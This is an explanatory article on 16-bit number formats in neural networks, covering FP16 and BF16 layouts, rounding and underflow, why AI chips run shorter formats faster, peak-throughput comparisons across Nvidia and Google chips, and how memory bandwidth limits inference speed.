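# 16-bit arithmetic in neural networks: speed, accuracy and its place in compute forecasts

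## How a number is stored in 16 bits

A neural network is stored as a long list of numbers, called weights, with instructions for multiplying and adding them. 16-bit arithmetic means storing and multiplying these numbers in formats that use 16 binary digits (bits) per number. Until the late 2010s, the usual width was 32 bits. A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one, and modern AI chips multiply 16-bit numbers many times faster, so developers moved most of the work of training and running large models to the shorter formats, even though these store numbers less exactly. In this field, "precision" means the number of bits and how a format divides them, not the accuracy of a model's answers.

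Sixteen bits have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible patterns, and every number stored in 16 bits must be represented by one of them. The designer of a 16-bit format chooses which numbers the patterns represent.

### Sign, exponent and mantissa

Floating-point formats are a binary version of scientific notation. A physicist writes 0.00042 as 4.2 × 10⁻⁴, with the power of ten giving the size and the digits in front giving the detail. A floating-point number has a sign bit, then some exponent bits for the size, then some mantissa bits for the detail. Its value is

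value = (−1)ˢ × (1 + m/2ᵖ) × 2ᵉ⁻ᵇ

where s is the sign bit, e is the exponent field read as a whole number, m is the mantissa field read as a whole number, and p is the number of mantissa bits. The constant b, the bias, makes negative powers possible. The 1 inside the bracket takes up no storage: in binary scientific notation the leading digit is always 1, so there is no need to write it down. This is why Higham (2020), in *What is bfloat16 arithmetic*, credits each 16-bit format with one more bit of detail than it physically stores.

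FP32 is the 32-bit format that was the default for neural networks. FP16 is the 16-bit format from the same IEEE standard, with a bias of 15. BF16, or bfloat16, is a 16-bit format from the Google Brain research group, and it shares its exponent field and its bias of 127 with FP32. Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues (2019), in *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training*, and Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, both set the formats side by side, much as here:

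| | FP32 | FP16 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total bits | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Sign, exponent, mantissa bits | 1, 8, 23 | 1, 5, 10 | 1, 8, 7 |
| Largest value | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 65,504 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| Smallest normal value | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| Next number above 1 | 1.00000012 | 1.000977 | 1.007812 |
| Decimal digits, roughly | 8 | 4 | 3 |

FP16's five exponent bits can hold the whole numbers from 0 to 31, but the standard reserves 0 for zero and very small numbers, and 31 for infinity and NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as infinity minus infinity). In the formula, the remaining values, 1 to 30, give exponents from −14 to 15, so the largest finite FP16 number is (1 + 1023/1024) × 2¹⁵ = 65,504.

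No binary format can hold one third exactly. One third equals 1.3333… × 2⁻², and FP16 can store the factor 1.3333… only in steps of 1/1024. The closest it gets is 1 + 341/1024, which gives 0.33325. BF16 has three fewer mantissa bits, so its steps are eight times as large, at 1/128. Its closest factor is 1 + 43/128, which gives 0.33398. The BF16 error is also eight times the FP16 error.

The gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers grow. FP16 numbers are 1/1024 apart between 1 and 2, 1 apart between 1024 and 2048, and 32 apart above 32,768. In BF16, each of these gaps is eight times as wide. Higham gives 65,280, 65,536 and 66,048 as three consecutive BF16 numbers.

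### Rounding, underflow and overflow

The exact result of an addition or multiplication usually falls between two numbers that the format can hold, so the chip rounds it to one of them. The usual rule, round-to-nearest, chooses the closer number, or the one whose last mantissa bit is 0 if both are equally close.

In FP16, 2048 + 1 gives 2048. FP16 numbers from 2048 to 4096 are 2 apart, so the exact answer, 2049, is halfway between 2048 and 2050. Ties round to the number with an even mantissa field, which is 2048, because its field is 0 and that of 2050 is 1. The same happens in BF16 at 256. BF16 numbers just above 256 are 2 apart, so 257 is halfway between 256 and 258, and 256 + 1 gives 256.

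A program that counts by adding 1 in FP16 will therefore never get past 2048. The order of additions also matters. Adding 1 to 2048 a thousand times leaves 2048, while adding up the thousand ones first and then adding 2048 gives the correct answer, 3048. Matrix multiplication consists largely of long sums like this, so chips usually add up the products in FP32 even when the inputs have 16 bits.

A single rounding within the normal range changes a value by at most half a step, or about 0.05% of the value in FP16 and 0.4% in BF16.

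Underflow is a different kind of loss, in which a number too small for the format becomes zero. Below its smallest normal value, FP16 has subnormal numbers, which drop the leading 1 and are spaced 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) apart. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, converts smaller and smaller numbers to FP16 to find where they become zero. The number 10⁻⁶ is nearly unchanged, 10⁻⁷ becomes 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ because the closest available number is two steps above zero, and 10⁻⁸ becomes exactly 0.

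Numbers of that size are common in training. Birchfield also built a 12-layer network in which the correction signals for the first layer averaged 2.65 × 10⁻¹². None of them was zero in FP32, but all of them became zero when converted to FP16, so the first layer could never have learned anything. Birchfield chose this network as an extreme case, but the mechanism is the same in ordinary ones. BF16 can hold numbers down to about 10⁻³⁸, so none of these values would become zero. Wang and Kanwar (2019), in *BFloat16*, note that Google's chips don't support subnormal numbers and set anything smaller than that limit to zero.

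Overflow happens at the other end of the range, when a result is too large for the format and becomes infinity. FP16's limit is low enough that 70,000 becomes infinity, while BF16 stores it as 70,144, which is off by 0.2% but still usable. Infinities also spread, because further arithmetic on them gives more infinities or NaNs. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) warns that once such values get into an update, they damage the weights irreversibly. One option it suggests is to check for them and skip that update.

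### What a network computes

A network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and applies a simple function to the result, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next.

Training repeats the same step a great many times:

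1. In the forward pass, the program runs a batch of examples through the layers. For a layer with inputs X and weights W, the main work is the matrix product XW. At the end the program compares the output with the correct answer and expresses the error as one number, the loss.
2. In the backward pass, it goes through the layers in reverse and computes gradients, the rates at which the loss changes as each number in the network changes. If G is the gradient for a layer's output, the product GWᵀ gives the gradient for the layer's input (ᵀ means rows and columns swapped), and XᵀG gives the gradient for its weights.
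3. In the weight update, it multiplies each weight's gradient by a small constant, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight.

The backward pass has two matrix products for each one in the forward pass, so it takes about twice as long, which is the ratio Qi and colleagues assume. Gupta, Agrawal and colleagues (2015) point out in *Deep Learning with Limited Numerical Precision* that matrix multiplications take up most of the running time of all three parts (they count XᵀG as part of the update). Faster matrix multiplication therefore makes training faster.

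Subtracting the update from a weight takes little compute, but rounding to 16 bits causes some of its worst errors at this step. Suppose a weight is 1 and the update is 0.001. The next BF16 number below 1 is about 0.996, so 0.999 rounds back to 1. A thousand such updates would leave the weight at 1, although together they should have reduced it to zero. Mixed-precision training addresses this problem, among others, by doing most of the arithmetic in 16 bits and keeping a few sensitive steps in FP32.

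Using a trained model requires only the forward pass. To write a reply, the program runs a forward pass, picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. In training, the whole text already exists, so the program can process all its tokens in parallel. Training and generation therefore load a chip very differently, because training applies each weight matrix to thousands of tokens at a time, while generating a single user's reply applies it to one.

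### Counting the work

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, normally one addition or one multiplication. Multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so a forward pass takes roughly 2 FLOP per weight for each token. The backward pass takes twice that, so training takes roughly 6 in total. Ignoring some smaller terms, a model with 10 billion weights needs about 60 billion FLOP for every token of training text.

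FLOP/s is the number of floating-point operations per second. An operation on two numbers counts as one FLOP whether they are 16-bit or 32-bit, so a figure in FLOP/s means little unless the number format is given.

The figure on a chip's data sheet is its peak throughput, the rate it would reach if every arithmetic circuit were busy in every clock cycle. A small prototype by Gupta and colleagues shows where such numbers come from. They laid out a grid of 28 by 28 circuits on a reprogrammable chip, each able to do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, at an estimated 166 million cycles per second. 784 × 2 × 166 million comes to 260 billion operations per second, which is the throughput they report. (Strictly these are not FLOP, since the prototype did not use floating point.)

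Real workloads fall short of peak throughput because circuits sit idle while data arrives from memory or another chip, or when a matrix does not fill the grid. Utilisation is the share of peak throughput that a workload reaches. A chip with a peak of 100 trillion FLOP/s that does 40 trillion FLOP of useful work in a second is running at 40% utilisation.

### From 32 bits to 16

FP32 was the normal choice for training in 2015, and Narang and colleagues still described it as standard two years later. FP32 hardware came from more traditional kinds of computing, which often need the precision. Gupta and colleagues argued that neural networks do not need this precision, because learning from noisy data tolerates a good deal of extra noise. They tried to train networks in 16 bits.

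Fixed-point numbers have no exponent, so every value is a multiple of one fixed step. With 14 of the 16 bits after the binary point, the step is 2⁻¹⁴ (about 0.00006) and the range runs from −2 to just under 2. Under round-to-nearest, a weight update smaller than half a step leaves the weight unchanged. Stochastic rounding preserves such updates on average by rounding up or down at random, with the nearer step more likely. A value three tenths of the way from one step to the next rounds up with probability 0.3. A single rounding can have a larger error than under round-to-nearest, but the average error is zero, so an update of a tenth of a step moves the weight by a full step about one time in ten.

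The first tests used MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. A convolutional network, the usual design for images at the time, misclassified 0.77% of the test images after training in FP32. In 16-bit fixed point, training failed to converge with round-to-nearest but reached an error of 0.83% with stochastic rounding. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, the error was 24.6% in FP32 and 25.4% in 16 bits with stochastic rounding, while training with round-to-nearest failed after a few passes through the data. With only 12 bits after the point, the CIFAR-10 error rose to 28.8%, and some further training at 20 bits reversed most of that increase.

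So 16 bits could be enough, at least for small networks. But the sums inside each matrix multiplication used many more bits, and only the finished result was converted back to 16. Narang and colleagues also considered it unclear whether the method would work for larger image networks, or for the recurrent networks then common for speech and text.

The format that did become standard began as a way to save space. Jouppi (2024) says in the talk *ML* that Google's software already stored FP32 values in 16 bits by cutting off the lower half, which keeps the sign, the whole exponent and the top seven mantissa bits. Kalamkar and colleagues trace this to DistBelief and TensorFlow, Google's systems for training across many machines, where it reduced traffic between the machines. Cutting off digits is a crude way to round because it always moves a number towards zero, so the errors add up in one direction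 (one third becomes 0.3320, although 0.3340 is closer).

When Google's engineers designed the TPUv2, the company's first chip for training, they judged the range of FP16 too narrow. They also noticed that if they fed BF16 numbers into the multipliers, kept every bit of the products and added them in FP32, the chip would reproduce the results of the existing software with much smaller multipliers. They then improved the results by rounding to the nearest BF16 value instead of cutting off the extra bits. Wang and Kanwar explain that Google split the bits this way because, in the company's experience, networks were far more sensitive to the size of the exponent than to that of the mantissa. Nvidia added BF16 to its chips in 2020. The format soon became the usual choice for training large models because it has the range of FP32 and needs little special handling.

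## Why chips do 16-bit arithmetic faster

The Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, has a peak throughput of 67 trillion FLOP/s in FP32 and 990 trillion in FP16 or BF16, which is about 15 times as high with half as many bits per number. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits, which explains part of the gain. Most of the rest comes from matrix units, circuits that multiply small matrices in one instruction. The H100 has matrix units for 16-bit numbers but none for full FP32.

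### The circuit for one multiplication

To multiply two floating-point numbers, a chip combines their signs, adds their exponents and multiplies their mantissas. The signs and exponents need few transistors. The mantissas need many more, because the circuit does long multiplication, multiplying every bit of one mantissa by every bit of the other and then adding up the rows. Each pair of bits takes one logic gate to multiply, so the number of these gates grows with the square of the mantissa's width.

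The multiplication includes the leading 1 that the format doesn't store, so FP32 multiplies 24 bits by 24, FP16 multiplies 11 by 11, and BF16 multiplies 8 by 8. That makes 576, 121 and 64 pairs of bits. WikiChip, an online encyclopedia of chips, uses these squares as a rough measure of how much hardware a multiplier needs, and puts FP16 at 21% of FP32 and BF16 at 11%. Wang and Kanwar report similar ratios for actual silicon, with a BF16 multiplier about half the size of an FP16 one and an eighth the size of an FP32 one. Exponent bits add very little to the size, so Google could give BF16 the whole range of FP32 and still have a smaller multiplier than FP16 needs.

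Addition is more awkward in floating point. Adding 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.0 × 10⁻² requires first rewriting the smaller number as 0.042 × 10⁻². An adder circuit does the same in binary. It compares the exponents, shifts the smaller number's mantissa to align it with the larger's, adds the two mantissas, shifts the result if the leading digit has moved, and rounds.

The shifting takes a lot of circuitry. In *The Missing 2x*, Pitr designed a circuit that multiplies two BF16 numbers and adds the product to an FP32 total, and counted its logic gates. The 8-by-8 multiplier took about 680 gates and the two shifters 760. The multiplier is the largest part of an FP32 circuit, but at BF16's width the adder already takes as much circuitry, and shortening the inputs further doesn't shrink an FP32 adder. In *Neural Network Quantization & Number Formats From First Principles*, Patel (2024) likewise says that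 with 8-bit formats, multiplying takes little circuitry but adding up the products takes a lot.

### Energy and area per operation

In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally lists the energy and area for single operations. The energy figures, in picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule), come from a 2014 talk by the chip designer Mark Horowitz. They apply to an old 45-nanometre manufacturing process, so the ratios matter more than the absolute values.

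| Operation | Energy (pJ) | Area (µm²) |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 multiplication | 3.7 | 7,700 |
| FP16 multiplication | 1.1 | 1,640 |
| FP32 addition | 0.9 | 4,184 |
| FP16 addition | 0.4 | 1,360 |
| 32-bit integer multiplication | 3.1 | 3,495 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 | 282 |

The FP32 multiplier is 4.7 times as large as the FP16 one, close to the 4.8 expected if area grows with the square of the significand's width. It uses 3.4 times as much energy.

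The advantage is smaller when additions are included. An FP32 multiplication and an FP32 addition together take 4.6 pJ and 11,884 µm². Chips usually keep the running sum in FP32, so the fair comparison is with an FP16 multiplication and an FP32 addition, which together take 2.0 pJ and 5,824 µm². This reduces energy by a factor of 2.3 and area by a factor of 2. Dally (2026), in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, put the energy saving from FP32 to FP16 at a factor of four, reasoning that multiplication uses most of the energy and scales with the square of the width. The table above shows a somewhat smaller saving, even for multiplication alone.

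The energy an operation uses affects a chip's speed as well as its running costs. According to Patel, power is the fundamental limit on many AI chips, and the H100 reaches its power limit before its rated throughput. A chip that uses half the energy per operation can therefore run about twice as many operations per second within the same power limit.

### One instruction for many multiplications

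Before a processor does any arithmetic, it uses energy to fetch and decode the instruction and to fetch the numbers. On a GPU (a graphics processing unit, the type of chip that Nvidia makes), Dally puts this overhead at about 30 pJ per instruction, again in 45-nanometre terms. One FP16 multiplication and addition takes 1.5 pJ. If each instruction does only that, the overhead uses 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

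Nvidia's remedy was the tensor core, its name for a matrix unit, which first appeared in the V100 in 2017. As AnandTech's *NVIDIA Volta Unveiled* describes it, the unit computes AB + C, where A and B are 4-by-4 matrices of FP16 numbers and C is a 4-by-4 matrix of running totals, in FP16 or FP32. With FP32 totals, it works like this:

1. The unit takes in the 16 numbers of A, the 16 of B and the 16 totals in C.
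2. For each of the 16 positions in the result, it multiplies the four numbers in a row of A by the four in a column of B. That makes 64 multiplications. The product of two 11-bit mantissas has at most 22 bits and FP32 has room for 24, so the products need no rounding.
3. It adds the four products at each position to the running total there. That makes 64 additions.
4. It returns the 16 new totals, which serve as C for the next pair of blocks.

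To multiply large matrices, the chip cuts them into blocks and repeats these steps along a row of blocks in one matrix and a column of blocks in the other. Each instruction takes in 48 numbers to do 128 operations, while doing the same work with 64 separate multiply-adds would take in 192 numbers.

By Dally's figures, the arithmetic in one matrix instruction takes 110 pJ, while the overhead is still 30 pJ. Overhead therefore drops from nearly all of the energy to about a fifth, and Dally says it is now about 11% in the GPUs Nvidia ships. The energy per operation, including overhead, falls from 15.8 pJ to 1.1 pJ. The saving comes entirely from spreading the overhead over more operations, since each multiply-add inside the matrix instruction takes about 1.7 pJ, slightly more than a separate one in FP16.

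Nvidia's data sheet for the V100 (2019) shows the effect on throughput. The chip has 5,120 ordinary cores, which each do one FP32 multiply-add per clock cycle, and 640 tensor cores, which each do 64 multiply-adds. A multiply-add counts as two operations, so the ordinary cores do 10,240 operations per cycle and the tensor cores do 81,920. At about 1.53 billion cycles per second, the ordinary cores reach 15.7 trillion FLOP/s and the tensor cores reach 125 trillion.

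Google's TPUs take the idea further with a systolic array, a large grid of multiply-add cells. Wang and Kanwar say the grid is 128 by 128 in the second and third TPU generations. In the version Pitr explains, each cell holds one weight while the inputs stream through the grid. Each cell multiplies the incoming input by its weight, adds the product to the partial sum from the cell above and passes the new sum to the cell below. The cells need no individual instructions and don't access memory. For a 256-by-256 grid, Jouppi estimates that the chip uses each fetched number more than 100 times and that the overhead energy per operation falls by more than a factor of ten.

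### Peak throughput by format

Nvidia often advertises "sparse" throughput. Since the A100, its matrix units have been able to skip half of the multiplications if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, which doubles the nominal speed. Ordinary networks don't have zeros in this pattern, so the relevant figure is the dense one, which assumes no multiplications are skipped.

The table below gives peak dense throughput in trillions of operations per second. The FP32 column is for ordinary cores. TF32 is a 19-bit Nvidia format with FP32's exponent size and FP16's 10-bit mantissa. INT8 is 8-bit integer, FP8 is 8-bit floating point, and NVFP4 is Nvidia's 4-bit format, in which small blocks of numbers share a scale factor. A dash means the chip lacks the format or has no comparable figure.

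| Chip | FP32 | TF32 | FP16 or BF16 | INT8 | FP8 | NVFP4 | 16-bit ÷ FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia P100 (2016) | 10.6 | – | 21.2 (FP16 only) | – | – | – | 2 |
| Nvidia V100 (2017) | 15.7 | – | 125 (FP16 only) | – | – | – | 8 |
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 20 | 156 | 312 | 624 | – | – | 16 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 67 | 495 | 990 | 1,980 | 1,980 | – | 15 |
| Nvidia GB200, per GPU (2024) | 90 | 1,200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 28 |
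| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 130 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 250 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 31 |
| Google TPU v6e (2024) | – | – | 918 | 1,836 | – | – | – |

The P100 row comes from Nvidia's data sheet. The P100 and V100 predate the sparsity feature, so their figures are dense. For the A100, slides from an ACM talk list dense and sparse values side by side. Dally also lists both for the H100, but he gives 1,000 trillion for TF32 without saying whether it is dense or sparse. It must be the sparse value, because *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, lists a dense peak of 495 trillion. Most of the FP32 column and the GB200's TF32 and 16-bit figures come from Epoch AI's database of AI chips.

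Speed figures for Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and GB200, are the easiest to get wrong. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) lists the B200 at 10,000 trillion operations per second in FP8 and 20,000 trillion in 4 bits, without mentioning that both are sparse rates. Two other sources point to dense rates of half as much. Tom's Hardware reports that Rubin's 35,000 trillion for NVFP4 training is 3.5 times Blackwell's figure, which puts Blackwell at 10,000 trillion, and Lockwood's notes on Rubin racks imply about 5,000 trillion in FP8 for the later Blackwell Ultra. Pitr lists the B200 at 5,000 trillion in BF16, twice its dense rate, next to dense figures for Google's chips, which makes the B200 look twice as fast as it is.

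In its footnotes for Rubin, Nvidia labels the NVFP4 training figure of 35,000 as dense and the NVFP4 inference figure of 50,000 as sparse. The second is not twice the first, so halving a sparse figure no longer gives the dense one.

TPUs have no separate FP32 entry because they do FP32 multiplications by running the numbers through the BF16 matrix unit several times, as Wang and Kanwar explain.

### How much comes from the shorter numbers

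In 2023 Epoch AI compared 47 chips used for machine learning, released from 2010 onwards. On average, a chip's 16-bit matrix units ran about 8 times as fast as its FP32 arithmetic. The average was about 5 times for TF32, 13 for INT8 and 18 for 4-bit integers. The H100's ratios were higher, at about 7 for TF32, 15 for FP16 and 30 for INT8. The averages come from few chips (only eight had a figure for 16-bit matrix units), and Epoch AI left out chips whose shorter formats were no faster. They describe dedicated hardware up to 2023, and the ratios for the newer GB200 and Rubin are much higher.

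Halving the bits explains only part of an 8-fold or 15-fold speedup. Epoch AI also credits the new matrix instructions, data compression and the removal of surplus buffers, and says Nvidia probably optimised the H100 for the short formats.

The P100 shows the effect of width most clearly because it has no matrix units. It runs FP16 exactly twice as fast as FP32, by packing two FP16 numbers into the space of one FP32 number and working on both with one instruction. Later chips can also do FP16 arithmetic in their ordinary cores, and Epoch AI's database lists those speeds separately. The V100 performs 15.7 trillion operations per second in FP32, 31 trillion in FP16 on its ordinary cores, and 125 trillion in FP16 on its tensor cores. Its total speedup of 8 is therefore a factor of 2 from width multiplied by a factor of 4 from the matrix units. The corresponding H100 speeds are 67, 130 and 990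 trillion, which give factors of about 2 from width and 7.5 from the matrix units.

On other chips, the speedup is split differently between ordinary cores and tensor cores. The A100's ordinary cores run FP16 four times as fast as FP32, and its tensor cores add another factor of four. On the RTX 4090, a gaming card, ordinary cores run FP16 and FP32 at the same speed (83 trillion operations per second), so the whole fourfold gain comes from the tensor cores.

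Using TF32 as the intermediate step splits the speedup in the opposite order, with the matrix unit's contribution first. The A100 and H100 run TF32 seven to eight times as fast as FP32, and 16-bit formats twice as fast as TF32. But TF32 multipliers work on 11-bit significands, as FP16 multipliers do, so the speedup from FP32 to TF32 already includes part of the benefit of shorter numbers.

Any such split depends on which saving is counted first, because the two interact. The table below illustrates this with Dally's energy figures, in picojoules per operation, with 30 pJ of overhead for each instruction. The FP32 matrix instruction is hypothetical, and the calculation slightly underestimates its energy use because fetching longer numbers would take more energy.

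| | FP32 | FP16 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One multiply-add per instruction | 17.3 | 15.8 |
| One 4-by-4 matrix product per instruction | 2.5 | 1.1 |

Without a matrix unit, shorter numbers save only about 9%, because the overhead is much larger than the arithmetic. (The P100 does better because its packed instructions share the overhead between two multiply-adds.) With a matrix unit, arithmetic makes up most of the total, and shorter numbers save a factor of 2.3. Shorter numbers and a matrix unit together (top left to bottom right) save a factor of 16, close to the actual speed ratios of the A100 and H100. For those two chips, it is reasonable to attribute a factor of about 2 to number width and 7 to 8 to the matrix unit.

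The ratio also depends partly on what companies choose to build. Nvidia could have put FP32 matrix units into these chips, but neural networks had little use for them. Other companies chose differently. In Epoch AI's data, AMD's MI300X runs 16-bit formats about 8 times as fast as FP32, and the BR100 from the Chinese company Biren only about 4 times. The ratio also depends on which FP32 speed is used as the baseline. Wccftech, a hardware news site, reproduces a Rubin specification that lists 400 trillion FLOP/s for FP32 matrix multiplication, three times the 130 for general FP32 work. With the higher figure as the baseline, Rubin's 16-bit formats are 10 times as fast rather than 31.

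### Dally's account of a thousandfold gain

Nvidia's K20X, from 2012, had a peak of 3.94 trillion FLOP/s in FP32. The H100 reaches 4,000 trillion operations per second in 8 bits with sparsity, about a thousand times as many. Dally attributes a factor of 16 to number formats, 12.5 to complex instructions such as the matrix product, 2.5 to better manufacturing and 2 to sparsity, which multiply to 1,000. The 2024 update ends with the B200, which reaches 20,000 trillion in 4 bits. Its factors are 32 for number formats, 12.5 for instructions, 3 for manufacturing, 2 for sparsity and 2 for putting two pieces of silicon in one package. These multiply to 4,800, while the actual gain is about 5,100.

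The chart behind these numbers counts different operations over time, from dense 32-bit ones in 2012 to sparse 4-bit ones in 2024. A program that needed FP32 for all its arithmetic gained far less than the chart shows. FP32 throughput rose from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the K20X to 67 trillion on the H100, a factor of 17.

With that figure, the peak speeds split the same thousandfold gain into factors of 17 for faster FP32, 15 for the move to 16-bit matrix units, 2 for the move to 8 bits and 2 for sparsity. Number formats and matrix instructions together then account for a factor of 30, whereas Dally's factors for them multiply to 200.

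The gap arises because Dally starts from the resources that arithmetic requires. His factor of 16 for number formats assumes that arithmetic needs a quarter of the resources each time the bits halve, but the H100 runs 8-bit formats only twice as fast as 16-bit ones. He also measures manufacturing by performance per watt, which leaves out that an H100 draws about three times as much power as a K20X. Dally's factors are a designer's estimate of where the efficiency came from. The ratios between a chip's peak speeds are a better guide for someone deciding whether to switch formats on a chip they already have.

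Dally's attribution is also rough. In the 2026 talk, he credits a factor of 4 to the step from 32 to 16 bits, another 4 to the step to 8 bits and almost 4 to the step to 4 bits. These multiply to nearly 64, but he gives the total as 32, which leaves only a factor of 2 for the last step.

### Rubin and the end of simple doubling

Through Blackwell, Nvidia's matrix units doubled in speed each time the number of bits halved. The GB200 does 2,500 trillion operations per second in 16 bits, 5,000 trillion in FP8 and 10,000 trillion in NVFP4. Rubin, which Nvidia began shipping in 2026, does 4,000, 17,500 and 35,000 trillion. Going from 16 to 8 bits now makes the chip 4.4 times as fast, while going from 8 to 4 still doubles its speed.

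The old rule came from how designers lay out data. Wires and registers that carry one 16-bit number can carry two 8-bit numbers, so doubling throughput is the natural target, though even that takes extra circuits. TPU v4 ran INT8 no faster than BF16. Pitr explains that a BF16 cell already contains an 8-by-8 multiplier, which can handle one pair of 8-bit integers per cycle, and that Google's chips worked roughly this way up to v4. To process two pairs per cycle, the cell needs a second multiplier and a three-input adder. In Pitr's own design, these additions made the cell a little over 20% larger and doubled its INT8 throughput. Google's later chips, such as TPU v5e and v6e, run INT8 twice as fast as BF16.

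The multipliers alone would allow FP8 to run more than twice as fast as FP16. In the FP8 variant with three mantissa bits, a multiplier combines 4 bits with 4 bits, or 16 pairs of bits, compared with 121 for FP16. Rubin's FP8 speed is closer to what the multipliers would allow, though adding up the products still limits it.

Nvidia also chose which short formats to make fast. According to the specification that Wccftech reproduces, Rubin performs 250 trillion INT8 operations per second, a seventieth of its FP8 rate and a twentieth of the GB200's INT8 rate. INT8 and FP8 both use 8 bits, and they ran at the same speed on the H100. Integer circuits are, if anything, cheaper to build, so the difference reflects what Nvidia expects its customers to run.

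Anyone who stays with 16 bits therefore gains less from the newest chips than the headline figures suggest. Moving from a GB200 to a Rubin GPU multiplies peak throughput by 1.6 in BF16, but by 3.5 in FP8 or NVFP4. The H100 ran 16-bit arithmetic at half its highest dense rate, while Rubin runs it at about a ninth of its highest dense rate.

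## Memory traffic and the speed reached in practice

A model's weights sit in separate memory chips next to the processor, which has to read them before multiplying with them. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second but read only about 3.3 trillion bytes per second, or 1.65 trillion 16-bit numbers. To reach its peak speed, it has to do about 600 operations for each number it reads, and many workloads do far fewer.

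### Arithmetic intensity

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program does per byte it moves to or from memory. A chip's peak throughput divided by its memory bandwidth gives the intensity at which the two limits meet, which *KernelSight-LM* (2026) and others call the ridge point. For the H100 it is 990 ÷ 3.3 = 300 FLOP per byte. Below the ridge point, memory limits the speed, and above it arithmetic does. As a formula:

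running time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak throughput) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives two reasons for using the longer of the compute time and the memory time instead of their sum. One time is often so much longer that the other hardly matters, and a chip can load the next layer's weights while it is still computing the current layer.

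Using 16 bits instead of 32 halves the bytes moved, so it halves the memory time on any chip. It also cuts the arithmetic time, by a factor that depends on the chip and is about 15 on an H100 compared with ordinary FP32. The speedup a user gets depends on which of the two times was longer.

The ridge point differs a lot between chips. *GQLA* (2026) puts it at about 295 for Nvidia's H800 but only 31 for the H20-3e, an export-restricted chip with more bandwidth and about a seventh of the compute. It has generally risen over time. Epoch AI's 2023 hardware survey found that the throughput of machine-learning chips had doubled every 2.3 years, but their memory bandwidth only every 4 years.

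### Writing a reply

Suppose an H100 runs a model with 8 billion weights for a single user. In 16 bits the weights take up 16 GB, and the chip has to read all of them for every token it produces. At a memory bandwidth of 3.3 TB/s, that takes 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic is 2 FLOP per weight, or 16 billion FLOP per token, which takes 0.016 milliseconds at peak throughput. So the matrix units are idle more than 99% of the time, and the user gets at most about 200 tokens per second.

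In FP32 the weights take up 32 GB, which limits generation to about 100 tokens per second. Using 16 bits therefore makes the reply twice as fast, even though the chip's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 15 times its FP32 peak.

A server can do better by writing many replies at once, because it reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) derives the effect for one layer. With M replies and an N-by-K matrix of BF16 weights, the layer does 2MNK operations and reads 2NK bytes, so its intensity is M FLOP per byte. On an H100, arithmetic therefore becomes the limit at about 300 simultaneous replies. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gets 295 from slightly more exact specifications.

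The table below applies the formula to the 8-billion-weight model and gives the maximum number of tokens per second for all users together. It counts only the weights. TF32 numbers take up a full 32 bits in memory.

| Simultaneous replies | FP32 | TF32 | 16 bits | 16 bits ÷ FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| 32 | 3,300 | 3,300 | 6,600 | 2 |
| 100 | 4,200 | 10,300 | 20,600 | 5 |
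| 300 | 4,200 | 30,900 | 61,900 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 4,200 | 30,900 | 61,900 | 15 |

FP32 arithmetic starts to limit speed at about 40 replies, and from there the speedup from using 16 bits grows from 2 times to 15 times. 16-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as TF32 in every row, because 16-bit numbers need half the bytes and the matrix units process them twice as fast.

Real servers stay below these limits. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism* timed a model with 3 billion weights writing 32 replies with FP32 arithmetic. The H100 reached only 11 to 18 trillion of its peak 67 trillion FLOP/s, because the multiplications were too small to occupy the whole chip. On four of the five kinds of layer, it was no faster than an L40S, which has less than half its bandwidth. Epoch AI fitted its formula to 111 real runs of a very large model, Kimi K2.5. The fit gave 65% of peak throughput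 when arithmetic was the limit and 30% of peak bandwidth when memory was. The 30% includes delays from traffic between chips, so a small model on one chip should reach a higher share.

A model processes all of a prompt's tokens in parallel, so even one prompt of a few thousand tokens is well above the ridge point, and 16-bit matrix units deliver much more of their advantage than when the model writes its reply. Servers therefore process new prompts on arithmetic circuits that would otherwise be idle while waiting for memory. They also use a small model to predict the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this prediction method triples the speed of writing for a fixed number of users, as long as memory limits that speed.

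### The cache of past tokens

The table leaves out a second kind of memory traffic. To choose the next token, a language model compares the current one with all the earlier ones, a step called attention. The program keeps two lists of numbers for each earlier token, the keys and values, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Singh gives the size of this cache as

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

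where the heads are parallel copies of the attention calculation within a layer. Meta's Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, so in 16 bits each token adds 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 0.13 MB. In FP32 it would add twice as much. A conversation of 8,000 tokens has a 16-bit cache of about 1 GB.

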